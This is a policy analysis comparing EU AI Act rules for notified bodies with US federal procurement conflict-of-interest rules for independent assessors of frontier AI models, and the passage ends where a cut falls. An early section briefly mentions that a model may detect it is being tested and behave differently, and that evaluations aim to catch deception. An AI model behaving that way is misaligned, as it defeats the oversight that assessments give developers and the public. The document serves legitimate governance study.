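# Independence rules for assessors of frontier AI models: EU notified bodies compared with US contract conflict rules

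## What an independent assessor is and how independence can be lost

In AI safety, an independent assessor is a person or body outside a developer that tests the developer's models, or examines how the developer handles their risks, and reports the findings. Demand for such reports is strongest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art, while some laws define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. Assessment of these models is still largely voluntary. Under the White House Accord of 29 September 2026, for example, six companies promised to use outside auditors or evaluators and have until 31 December to hire them (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model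 safety’*).

Readers have reason to doubt a report by an assessor who needs the developer's goodwill. Lawmakers faced the same problem in government purchasing and product safety long before AI, and they wrote two quite different kinds of rules to address it.

### What assessors do

Part of the assessor's work is to give the model tasks that measure what it can do, such as help with a cyberattack, and what it tends to do, such as deceive its user. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, divides its outside testing into independent evaluations of risk areas such as biosecurity, reviews of the company's own test methods, and sessions in which specialists try the model on real tasks from their field. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside testers use the same interface as ordinary customers and do not see the model's internals.

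The rest of the work is auditing the developer, which means checking which safeguards actually run, who can hold back a release, and what staff do when a model misbehaves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why tests of the finished model cannot replace such an audit. A model can do serious harm inside the company long before release. Many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. The argument holds regardless of who makes it, though Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it is an assessor that wants the access these audits require.

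Two recent exercises illustrate the practice. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, got access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning text. Transluce, another nonprofit, agreed to a six-week pilot on site at OpenAI. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the job as a review of the company's internal alignment evaluations, which are meant to catch behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's staff there are embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, ideally with access close to an employee's.

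### Why the developer's own word is not enough

A developer decides how much safety is enough while it races its competitors to release. Brundage and colleagues describe the resulting pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early. They also point to a problem that would remain if everyone meant well: close-knit teams talk themselves out of doubts. Their cautionary case from another industry is the Boeing 737 MAX, where they blame excessive self-certification for letting commercial pressure override safety. (Several of the paper's 48 authors work for assessors, which would gain from more auditing.)

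Some direct evidence comes from AI. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a report on its own risks, with a section on AI that automates AI research. METR (2026) reviewed that section and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey about model use, and METR objected to the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing. METR's judgment concerns the argument and does not show that the risk was high.

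The next report, in August, is a subtler case. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's review did not change the main conclusion, but it changed how close to the threshold readers should think the company was, which is probably the most that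 a good assessment will usually do.

Developers accept a version of this argument. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, writes that outside assessment can confirm safety claims, bring in independent methods and fill gaps in expertise, "where appropriate". Much of the dispute is about who decides when it is appropriate.

### Independence, impartiality and competence

Independence is freedom from ties that give the assessor a stake in the result. Impartiality is weighing the evidence without favour, and competence is the ability to do the work. People use these words loosely, but an assessor can easily have one of these qualities without the others. An assessor with shares in a developer might still write a fair report, and one with no ties might dislike the company too much to judge it fairly or lack the skill to find a flaw.

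Complaints about METR show why the difference between impartiality and independence matters. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement that has long put money and careers into AI risk. This is an objection to their impartiality, and a rule about shareholdings and fees would not address it. Curi also reports that a lead outside investigator of an OpenAI security incident is married to Paul Christiano, who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. That raises a question of independence, and METR treated it as one, responding that Christiano's appointment came after the investigation ended and that METR takes no money from frontier developers.

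Rules mostly target independence because outsiders can check share registers, contracts and payroll records for ties, but they can't inspect an assessor's state of mind. Such rules therefore exclude some fair-minded people who have ties.

Independence rules may also exclude capable assessors. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, says that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. Many people with those skills have worked for a frontier developer, and many still hold its shares. Brundage and colleagues fear that a flat ban on shareholders would leave too few auditors. They would bar only lead auditors from direct holdings in the company under audit and require everyone else to disclose theirs.

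### Capture and its six routes

Capture, a concept from the study of government, occurs when an assessor or regulator serves the interests of the firms it is meant to check. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's view that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and then run mainly for the industry's benefit. *Brainrot* (2026) defines capture more broadly, to include any special interest that displaces the public's. Neither definition requires bribery, and *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says explicitly that the process need not be corrupt. Frontier AI has all the conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* lists as making capture more likely: fast technical change, an industry that knows far more than its regulators, and concentrated resources.

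Stigler was writing about public regulators. A private assessor is more exposed in one respect, because it has no legal power to make a developer give it access. It can lose its independence in six main ways.

Ownership is the most obvious way for an assessor to lose independence. A developer that owns part of an assessor can pressure its managers, who may favor the developer even without pressure because they know it invested in them. If a rival of the assessed developer owns a stake, the assessor has a reason to be harsh. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, including Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. Bak-Coleman, a sharp critic of the present arrangements, raises this case in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) but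 concedes that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is also unclear whether Anthropic still holds the stake.

Fees erode independence more slowly. An assessor that relies on one client for its income cannot afford to lose that client, and Tech Policy Press points out that many AI assessors are small enough for this to be a real risk. Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can follow when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Paying the same fee whatever the verdict only partly helps, because the auditor still wants to be hired again next year.

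An assessor that also sells consulting to the developer it assesses has a second income to protect and can end up assessing its own advice. AI offers only a small example so far. According to Bak-Coleman, a researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and whom OpenAI credits as a contributor to its published safety document for GPT-4o, later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating that model. A firm that sold a developer both services at once would have far more to lose than one person who had consulted for it earlier.

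Staff move both ways between assessors and developers. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. Such hires bring friendships with former colleagues and sometimes shares in their former employer. The prospect of a future job at the developer may be a stronger influence. While METR was assessing Anthropic in autumn 2026, one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR's disclosure form included a question about whether any evaluator *simultaneously* worked for the developer, and METR accurately answered "No". Bak-Coleman objects that the question doesn't cover pending offers or recent employment.

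An assessor can depend on a developer for access even when it receives no money. For that same assessment, METR took no payment from Anthropic, only free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held some fifteen interviews. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster, which may well be true. METR could still publish its broad conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In an earlier, lighter review, Anthropic could veto publication entirely.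 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the reviewers changed no conclusion during the company's review. So there is no sign here that METR softened its findings. The concern is that an assessor can lose its next invitation without ever learning why.

Socialising with a developer's staff can also make assessors less independent. Chiodo describes embedded auditors who get a desk and a badge, go to Friday drinks and end up reluctant to criticise people they now like. In the same article, the law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". However, assessors kept at arm's length see less. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive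 than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised.

Finally, independence can be lost if a developer influences the authority that decides who qualifies as an assessor, because the developer then has no need to win over the assessors themselves. Curi reports that in September 2026 the White House favoured letting the industry police itself, and that one official said the top companies needed to agree on what they wanted. Some officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the companies. Nothing in that account is improper, but it does mean that the companies had a large say in who would assess them, and an assessor's disclosure form would not reveal that.

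Assessors have proposed minimum terms of their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would rule out ownership by frontier developers, other significant business with them, and pay that depends on findings. The letter is not legally binding, and the EU and US approaches differ in where they would place binding requirements.

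### Two kinds of rule

The contract-by-contract rule comes from US procurement law. Before a government agency awards a contract, an official checks whether the firm has a conflict of interest for that job. The legal term is organizational conflict of interest, which means that a contractor's other business or relationships may bias its work or give it an unfair advantage. The kind that matters most for an assessor is impaired objectivity, where the contractor's judgement could affect its own interests or a client's. Suppose an agency wants a frontier model tested, and one bidder also advises that model's developer on security. The official has to deal with that relationship before awarding the contract. If the next contract concerns a product in which neither the bidder nor its clients have any interest, the same firm can compete for it without giving up its advisory work. This keeps scarce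 experts available, but an official has to identify any conflicts anew for each contract.

The structural independence rule comes from EU product-safety law and determines whether a firm may be an assessor at all, whatever the particular job. The AI Act's version, in the European Commission's *Article 31* text, requires the assessing body to be independent of the provider it assesses and of that provider's competitors. It also bars the body from taking part in designing or marketing high-risk AI systems and from doing consultancy that could compromise its judgement. Separate paragraphs cover impartiality and competence. The security adviser in the example would probably have to choose between advising and assessing. An authority can check much of this before any particular assessment begins, but the rule leaves fewer eligible firms.

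The EU rule, however, does not apply to frontier models as such. It governs notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has approved and notified to the European Commission and the other member states to carry out conformity assessment, the procedure that shows whether a product meets its legal requirements. In the AI Act, conformity assessment covers only the requirements for high-risk AI systems, according to the definition in Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment*. Under the original wording in the European Commission's *Article 43* text, which a 2026 amendment has since changed, notified bodies assess only some biometric systems and some products that already fall under EU safety law, while providers of the other listed high-risk systems assess their own. General-purpose models have a separate chapter. The code of practice for them calls for independent assessment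 in some situations, as Tech Policy Press notes, but that is not certification by a notified body. A legislator who wanted notified-body independence for the assessors of frontier models would have to write a rule extending it to them from other products.

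## Checking for conflicts contract by contract under US procurement rules

When a US federal agency pays for a test of a frontier model, conflict-of-interest rules already apply to the tester, without Congress having to pass an AI law first. The rules are in *Subpart 9.5* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs how federal agencies buy goods and services. The contracting officer, who awards and manages the agency's contracts, applies them. The subpart covers nonprofits as well as companies, which matters because METR, Transluce and some other well-known assessors are nonprofits. It also says that conflicts are especially likely in consulting and technical evaluation.

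In a hypothetical case, a federal agency is considering giving its caseworkers developer A's model and wants an outside safety evaluation before it decides. One likely bidder is a small firm with excellent testers. The firm also sells training data to developer B, A's closest rival, and gets a third of its income from B.

### The three kinds of conflict

Subpart 9.5 rests on two concerns, biased work and unfair advantage. Decisions on bid protests, in which a losing bidder challenges an award, turned these concerns into three kinds of organizational conflict. A Defense Department (DoD) proposal traced the three kinds to a 1995 decision involving Aetna Government Health Plans. The clearest definitions are in a later proposed rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), which was published in the Federal Register in January 2025 and is not in force.

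Impaired objectivity means that a firm or its affiliate has, or may have, an interest or incentive to give the government biased advice. The data seller has this problem because its biggest customer gains if A's model does badly. The seller might also hope to win A as a customer, which would give it an incentive to assess A's model leniently. The officer does not need to work out which incentive is stronger, because a possible bias in either direction is enough to count as impaired objectivity.

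Biased ground rules arise when a firm's work on one government contract lets it influence the requirements or selection criteria for another. In one FAR example, a company that designs a training plan for an agency's staff may not then win the contract to run the training. The data seller would be in the same position if the agency had earlier paid it to draft the specification for this evaluation. The 2025 proposal would treat that as a conflict even if the seller had not intended any bias.

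A firm has unequal access to information when the government has given it material that other bidders lack and that could help it win. The other bidders could fairly complain if the agency had shown the data seller its confidential plans for model testing, but not if the firm had merely learned a lot from earlier government work, which the proposal calls a "natural advantage".

Biased ground rules and unequal access to information mostly harm rival bidders, while impaired objectivity harms the buyer, who may receive an inaccurate assessment of the model.

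Section 9.505-3 may not cover this case, although it appears to fit. It bars an agency from hiring a contractor to evaluate the contractor's own offers, or a competitor's, without proper safeguards for objectivity. Because "offers" means bids, the section would apply to a firm that helps an agency score competing bids, but probably not to one that tests a model before anyone has submitted a bid. The data seller is also a supplier to A's competitor, not a competitor of A, so a strict reader could conclude that the section doesn't cover it at all.

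That gap is less serious than it sounds, because Subpart 9.5 says that conflicts may arise in situations it does not list, and it directs officers to examine each case on its facts. In its closest example, a contractor helps a regulatory agency build a system for evaluating licence applications and then processes the applications. The agency should prohibit the contractor from consulting for any applicant during the work and for a reasonable period afterwards. The data seller is in a similar position, with developers in place of licence applicants, although the example concerns consulting and not the sale of data.

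### Before the agency invites bids

The officer has to look for conflicts as early as possible and deal with the significant ones before awarding the contract. At the start nobody knows who will bid, so the officer has to consider which types of firm would profit from a good or bad result for A. These include A's investors, suppliers and competitors, and firms like the data seller that earn part of their income from a competitor. The officer would also want to know how much of the work is judgement, because a verdict on whether the model's answers were "dangerous" leaves far more room for bias than a count of how often it completes a fixed set of tasks. The officer would also need to ask whether the tester will see A's confidential information or be able to bid for later work that depends on the results.

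Under the regulation, the contracting officer should look for conflicts by consulting first the government's own files and staff, and then outside sources such as trade journals, business registers and credit rating services. These sources would work tolerably well for large companies that publish accounts, but they may not show a private contract to supply training data. The officer should also take advice from lawyers and technical specialists, who may be the only people in the process to realise that selling training data gives a company a stake in which developer's model wins.

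If the officer finds a significant potential conflict, they write an analysis that recommends a course of action. They send it to the chief of the contracting office before the agency publishes its solicitation (the formal call for bids), along with a draft notice to bidders and, if necessary, a proposed contract clause. The chief weighs the benefits and drawbacks for the government and for bidders, then approves, changes or rejects the plan in writing. The notice has to describe the conflict the officer sees and the agency's proposed restraint on later activities. Here it might warn that business with A or any competing developer could affect a bidder's impartiality, and that the winner will have to refuse new work from those developers for a time.

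Subpart 9.5 also discourages unnecessary delay, burdensome requests for information and excessive paperwork. The officer has to document a judgement formally only when there is a substantive issue, so an officer who never learns of the contract with B may leave no record of having looked.

### What the bidder discloses

The contracting officer must consider any additional information that bidders provide, but the current subpart has no standard list of what they must disclose, and agencies write their own.

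The 2025 proposal would require the data seller to disclose, with its bid, all relevant information about any conflict and to describe its professional standards or internal procedures for preventing conflicts. The seller would also have to explain how it intended to deal with any conflict, state that its disclosure was complete to the best of its knowledge, and update the disclosure if the facts changed. The contracting officer could specify in advance which client or industry relationships bidders must report.

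That last power may be the most useful part of the proposal for model evaluations. A firm might honestly believe that selling data to B has nothing to do with testing A. If the solicitation requires it to list every contract with a frontier developer, it must disclose the sale anyway. The list has to be broad enough, though. METR's disclosure form, for example, did not cover pending job offers.

### Avoid, neutralize, mitigate or waive

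Suppose the firm reports its contract with B, and its bid is the best on technical grounds. The officer must then "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" the conflict. Subpart 9.5 does not define these verbs and they overlap, but each has a reasonably distinct meaning in this example.

Avoiding the conflict means removing it. The agency could exclude the firm, or the firm could give up its contract with B, though it probably won't because that contract provides a third of its income. A milder option is to change the work so that the conflict can't affect the results. The Federal Register text suggests writing the task so that it doesn't require subjective judgement, or taking advice from more than one contractor. The agency could set the test questions and scoring rules itself and pay the firm only to run the tests. It would then lose some of the expertise it was trying to buy, because good testers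 notice things that nobody thought to include in a fixed test.

Neutralizing the conflict means leaving the tie to B in place but preventing it from deciding the result. A second evaluator with no business in the industry could repeat a sample of the tests, or the agency's own specialists could grade the model's answers without seeing the firm's grades. Either option costs money and requires a second set of competent people.

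Mitigation lowers the risk but may not eliminate it. The usual tool is a firewall, an internal barrier that would help protect A's secrets by keeping staff who work on B's data away from the evaluation and its results. If a contractor sees other companies' proprietary information while advising the government, the FAR also requires it to sign agreements with those companies to protect the information and use it only for the job. The officer must obtain copies of the agreements.

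But a firewall does much less to address impaired objectivity, because the testers behind it and the managers who sign the report still know who pays for a third of the payroll. The 2025 proposal presents the firewall as a remedy for unequal access to information, so an officer who relied on it alone to resolve the data seller's conflict would be using it for the wrong problem.

A sensible officer would probably combine fixed tests where possible, a second evaluator for the parts that need judgement, and a firewall to protect A's secrets. The officer must award the contract to the apparent winner unless there is a conflict that cannot be avoided or mitigated. Before withholding the award, the officer must give the firm reasons and a chance to respond. If the agency wants to award the firm the contract despite an unresolved conflict, the agency head can waive the rules after a written request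 that sets out the extent of the conflict. The agency head can delegate this power, but no lower than the head of the contracting activity.

The proposal would give the contracting officer another option short of a waiver. Existing case law requires the officer to determine that a conflict has been adequately mitigated. Under the proposal, the officer could instead accept a low risk of impaired objectivity if it was manageable and the expected benefit of hiring the firm outweighed it, preferably with some mitigation as well. The officer could then lawfully accept the tie to B on the grounds that the firm's testers were the best available. This is reasonable where skills are scarce, but an agency could give the same reason for hiring the same contractor every year. Impaired objectivity is also the kind of conflict that most threatens an assessor's verdict. Agencies could require approval from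 someone above the contracting officer, but the proposal leaves that up to them.

### A contract with developer A, six months later

The firm wins the contract with these safeguards. Six months later, A offers the firm a data contract. How the firm must respond depends almost entirely on the clause that the officer put into the evaluation contract.

Under Subpart 9.5, agencies are expected to resolve most significant conflicts by limiting the contractor's eligibility for future contracts or subcontracts. In the typical case, a firm that writes a specification may not then supply the product. But the text also allows "some other restraint", and the example of the licensing contractor shows that a restraint can extend to private clients. Any restraint must last for a fixed, reasonable term that ends on a specific date or at an identifiable event.

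Suppose the clause bars the firm from new business with A or any competing developer until a year after it delivers its report. The firm then has to turn A down or persuade the agency to change the clause. If it signs with A anyway, it breaches its contract with the government.

Now suppose the officer was thinking only of B and wrote a clause that does not mention A. If the evaluation is finished, the firm can sign, and the report stands. If the evaluation is still running, the firm now has a strong reason to please the company it is judging, yet the subpart contains no standard duty to report a conflict that arises after the award. The 2025 proposal would add a duty to disclose any new or newly discovered conflict promptly and fully, and the contract could be terminated as a result.

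A ban on signing also leaves the firm's hopes intact. It may have had A in mind as a customer from the first day of testing. The proposal recognises this, and would let officers limit future contracting where the expectation of later work could impair the current job. A one-year limit weakens the temptation, though A will still be there as a possible customer in the second year. (Shares that an individual tester owns are a separate matter, since the FAR deals with personal conflicts of interest in Part 3.)

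### Where the rules stand now

Attempts to rewrite Subpart 9.5 go back at least fifteen years. The agencies responsible for the FAR proposed new conflict rules in April 2011 and withdrew them in March 2021 because so much time had passed. In December 2022 Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, which requires the FAR to define the three kinds of conflict, give examples and provide standard clauses that agencies can adapt.

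The agencies responded with a proposal on 15 January 2025. It would move the conflict rules from Part 9, on contractor qualifications, to Part 3, which it would retitle "Business Ethics and Conflicts of Interest". The law firm Steptoe called it a full rewrite that still preserves much of the existing coverage and writes the bid protest decisions into the regulation. Five days after publication, President Trump ordered a freeze on pending regulations, and Crowell & Moring's *FAR Council Proposes Substantial Changes to OCI Regulations* (2025) noted that the proposal was now subject to further review.

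A much larger project then overtook it. Executive Order 14275 of April 2025 directed the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, to simplify all of it. According to Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026), the aim is to keep only what is required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. In the first phase, the council published "model deviations", replacement texts that agencies could adopt without waiting for formal rulemaking. Virtually all agencies did so, as the law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

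The replacement for Part 3 came out in September 2025 without the new conflict rules. When adopting it, the Commerce Department (2025) told its staff that the text did not implement the January proposal and that "subsequent policy" would address the subject. Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* describes the same plan.

Formal rulemaking began in June 2026. Wiley calls the proposed changes to Part 3 primarily stylistic. Hogan Lovells lists personal conflicts of interest among the subjects that the new Part 3 would keep, but does not mention organizational ones. The FAR Council proposed a new Part 9 on 18 September and took comments until 19 October. According to another Wiley alert, *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, the council gave no date for final rules. In *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), Wiley expects the last set of proposals in 2026.

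The January 2025 proposal has not become a final rule. When the council rewrote Part 3 in 2025, it postponed the proposal but did not withdraw it. The overhaul could still incorporate it, as the June proposal for Part 40, on information and supply-chain security, did with seven earlier rulemakings, including another from January 2025.

Subpart 9.5 remains for now in the codified regulation, which took its current form in March 2026, and the procedure described here follows that text. In practice, however, an officer follows whatever replacement the agency has adopted. The GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, instructs its staff to use the overhauled Part 9 instead of the codified version. GSA's list of notable deletions, which it says is not exhaustive, does not include the subpart on conflicts. Anyone drafting from this model should check the agency's deviation and the September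 proposal before relying on a section number. An officer who wants to use the 2025 disclosure questions can do so before a rule is final, because the agency chooses the wording of the notice under Subpart 9.5.

### Fitting the restriction to the facts

An advantage of this procedure is that it restricts a firm only as far as the facts require. In one of the FAR's examples, a company directs the engineering of a submarine's powerplant. It may not supply parts for the powerplant, but it may supply the navigation equipment because the conflict does not cover it. The data seller could likewise test an unrelated hospital scheduling system for another agency the following month.

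The US approach also leaves room for firms with relevant expertise. The FAR states that agencies normally choose the firms that have done the most advanced work for development contracts, and it treats the resulting advantage as unavoidable and not unfair. Experts without ties are scarce in frontier AI, so a buyer with this much discretion can get a competent evaluation that a flat ban on ties might make impossible.

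That flexibility leaves much to one official, who has a contract to award and a general instruction to avoid delay. The official also considers the firm only in relation to a single purchase. If B's share of the firm's income rises from a third to two thirds during the evaluation, Subpart 9.5 does not require the firm to tell anyone unless the officer wrote that duty into the contract. No authority monitors the firm between contracts, whereas one would under a standing independence rule like those in some areas of US product safety.

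Subcontracting could leave another gap even if the 2025 proposal took effect. Morrison & Foerster's *Better Late Than Never* (2025) points out that the new rules would apply to main contracts for commercial services, which might well include model evaluations. But the proposal exempts subcontracts for commercial services. If the agency hired a large consultancy and the consultancy subcontracted the testing to the data seller on ordinary commercial terms, the proposed duty to report new conflicts would bind the consultancy but would not automatically extend to the data seller.

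### Only when the government is the buyer

These rules apply only when the government is buying something. Suppose A itself hired the data seller and published the evaluation when it launched the model. The data seller would have the same testers and the same contract with B, but there would be no solicitation or contracting officer, and Subpart 9.5 would not apply. A and the data seller could agree on strict conflict terms, weak ones or none. Even if the federal agency read the published report and chose A's model because of it, the data seller would owe the government no disclosure under these rules.

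This is usual in frontier AI, where assessors mostly deal directly with developers, and it will also be true of auditors whom developers hire under the White House Accord. A legislator could copy the procedure's questions and clauses into a rule for those assessments, but would also have to find someone to do the contracting officer's job. A's own purchasing department is a poor candidate because faults in the model could delay A's launch, whereas the agency in the example wants to hear about them before it commits itself.

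## Admitting and supervising a notified body under the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, an assessor must show that it is independent before it takes its first client, and a public authority can remove its status if it later stops being independent. Articles 28 to 39 set out the procedure, which follows Decision 768/2008/EC, the EU's general template for product-safety laws. In July 2026 the EU amended some of these articles through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which simplified parts of the Act and postponed others. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, lists changes to how a body applies but none to the independence requirements in Article 31.

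Suppose the data seller from the procurement example also wants to certify systems that identify people at a distance by their faces. Developers A and B both sell such a system, and B still provides a third of the firm's income. A notified body must be a legal person under the law of a member state, so the firm opens a subsidiary in the Netherlands.

### When a provider needs a notified body

The Act uses the word "provider" for the company that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. Most providers of high-risk systems never have to deal with a notified body. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, trace which procedure Article 43 assigns to which system. (All four work for Germany's national accreditation body, though they write in their own name.)

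The Act classes some systems as high-risk because they have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, education, employment or law enforcement. Outside biometrics, the provider checks its own system. A provider of a biometric system may do the same if it has fully applied harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the EU accepts as a way of meeting the law, or common specifications from the Commission. If there are no such standards yet, or the provider has applied only some of them, a notified body must examine its technical documentation and its quality management system (its internal procedures for controlling its work). Exceptions apply to systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities. Once the standards are complete, A and B could both choose to certify their own face-recognition systems.

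Other systems are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a toy, a lift or a medical device. The provider follows the product's existing assessment procedure, which also incorporates the AI requirements. The Omnibus clarifies that a high-risk AI component does not by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's own law lets manufacturers skip outside assessment by applying harmonised standards, they may still do so, provided they have also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements.

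Jacobs and colleagues object to how the Act defines this second category. An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product already needs a third-party assessment, and the lawmakers who decided which products need one mostly did not have AI in mind. A product can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules even if adding AI makes it much more dangerous. The four are accreditors and so have a professional interest in outside assessment, but the gap follows from the Act's wording. Lawmakers also acknowledge in the recitals that AI may add risks that product rules miss.

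The closest link to frontier models is in Article 75, as amended by the Omnibus. If A had built its face-recognition system on its own general-purpose model and the system needed an outside assessment, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, would be responsible for that assessment. The Commission would entrust the work to a notified body acting on its behalf, and could withdraw it immediately if the body did it badly. The body would check the face-recognition system against the high-risk requirements, but would not test whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

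Ordinarily, A would choose the notified body and pay it. Under the AI Office procedure, A still pays the body directly, but the text suggests that the Commission chooses it.

### From application to notification

The Dutch subsidiary applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. The application describes the assessments it wants to perform and the types of AI system in which it claims competence. The Omnibus added a standard list of types, with separate codes for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. Other codes describe the technology, including one for generative AI that covers systems built on general-purpose models. A body may assess only the types for which the authority has designated it, so a firm designated only for face recognition cannot certify medical devices.

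The consolidated articles in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, give an applicant two ways to prove that it meets Article 31. It can submit a certificate from a national accreditation body, the public authority that checks whether assessors are competent, or send the notifying authority all the evidence itself. Accreditation is the usual choice. Jacobs and colleagues report that the association of European accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065, a standard for organisations that certify products, for the AI Act's notified-body procedure. This preference is not legally binding. However, if a body meets a harmonised standard whose reference the EU has published, Article 32 presumes that it also meets the Article 31 requirements that the standard covers.

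If the notifying authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the file contains an accreditation certificate, and two months if it does not. The subsidiary can start work if nobody objects. Otherwise, the Commission consults the states concerned and the applicant, and then decides.

Two weeks is very little time for, say, the Spanish government to look into the customers of a Dutch company's parent, so in practice the outcome probably depends on the accreditation body and the home authority. This matters because other countries also rely on the resulting certificates, and a firm can choose where to set up its subsidiary.

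In principle, an assessor from outside the EU can also do a notified body's work under Article 39 if its country has an agreement with the EU and it meets Article 31 or an equivalent standard. A Californian nonprofit such as METR would need either a US agreement with the EU that covers this work or a European entity of its own.

The Omnibus also created a faster route to designation for bodies that already assess other products. Where the product law allows it, they can submit a single application and undergo one assessment covering both that law and the AI Act. Until they are designated under the AI Act, some of them may assess the AI in those products under their existing status, provided the authority has already checked that they meet four paragraphs of Article 31. Those paragraphs cover independence from companies with an interest, forbidden activities, professional integrity and competence.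 The check need not cover paragraph 6, which requires written procedures for impartiality, though the older product laws may well have required something similar. These bodies must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

### Conflict rules for the notifying authority

Article 28 also requires each member state to organise its notifying authority so that it is impartial and has no conflict of interest with the bodies it supervises. Officials who assess an applicant may not decide whether to notify it. The authority may not carry out conformity assessments itself or sell consultancy, because it would then be competing with the bodies it admits. It must also have enough competent staff, with expertise in fields such as information technology, AI and law. A member state may assign the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body.

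Separating the assessment from the decision is a sensible protection against an official who has spent months with an applicant and wants the application to succeed. US contracting has no exact equivalent, although the chief of the contracting office must approve a plan for dealing with a significant conflict.

Article 28's specific rules cover the notifying authority's ties to assessors but not its ties to AI developers. Article 70 requires national authorities to act independently and without bias, but it doesn't list forbidden relationships as Article 31 does for assessors. An official who expects to work for an AI developer in a few years could have a reason to admit lenient assessors, and Article 28 sets no waiting period before the official could take the job. A legislator worried that a few dominant firms might influence the choice of assessors would need stricter rules for the authority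 than the AI Act provides.

### Independence from the provider and its competitors

The first three of Article 31's twelve paragraphs set organisational requirements. A notified body must have legal personality, adequate resources and processes, suitable cybersecurity, and a structure with clear responsibilities and reporting lines that gives people confidence in its results. Cybersecurity would matter more for a frontier model than for most products, because an assessor with deep access could give a thief an easy way to reach the developer's secrets.

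Paragraph 4, in the European Commission's text, requires a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, of any other operator with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. The Act does not define independence for this purpose, and it sets no limit on shareholdings or on how much of a body's income may come from one company. The notifying authority therefore has to decide when a tie is too strong.

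Every notified body takes fees from the provider it assesses, and a body that certifies both A's system and B's takes fees from two competitors. Paragraph 4 must therefore permit ordinary assessment fees and apply to other ties. The Dutch subsidiary has such a tie through its parent's data contract with B. It could hardly claim independence when assessing B's system, and it has the same problem with A's, since B competes with A. The US rules on evaluating a competitor's offers left room for doubt about a company that merely supplies the competitor. Paragraph 4 leaves less doubt, because a supplier that depends on a customer is not independent of it.

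The phrase "any other operator" does not clearly cover investors. The Act defines an operator as a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor, and a fund that owns large stakes in both A and a notified body is none of these. The authority could still refuse the body on the ground that its structure fails to safeguard impartiality. A rule for frontier models based on this provision would do better to name investors explicitly.

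As an exception, paragraph 4 also lets a notified body use a system it has assessed if its operations require it. For example, the body could control entry to its offices with a face scanner it has certified. Staff may also use such systems for personal purposes.

### Design work and consultancy

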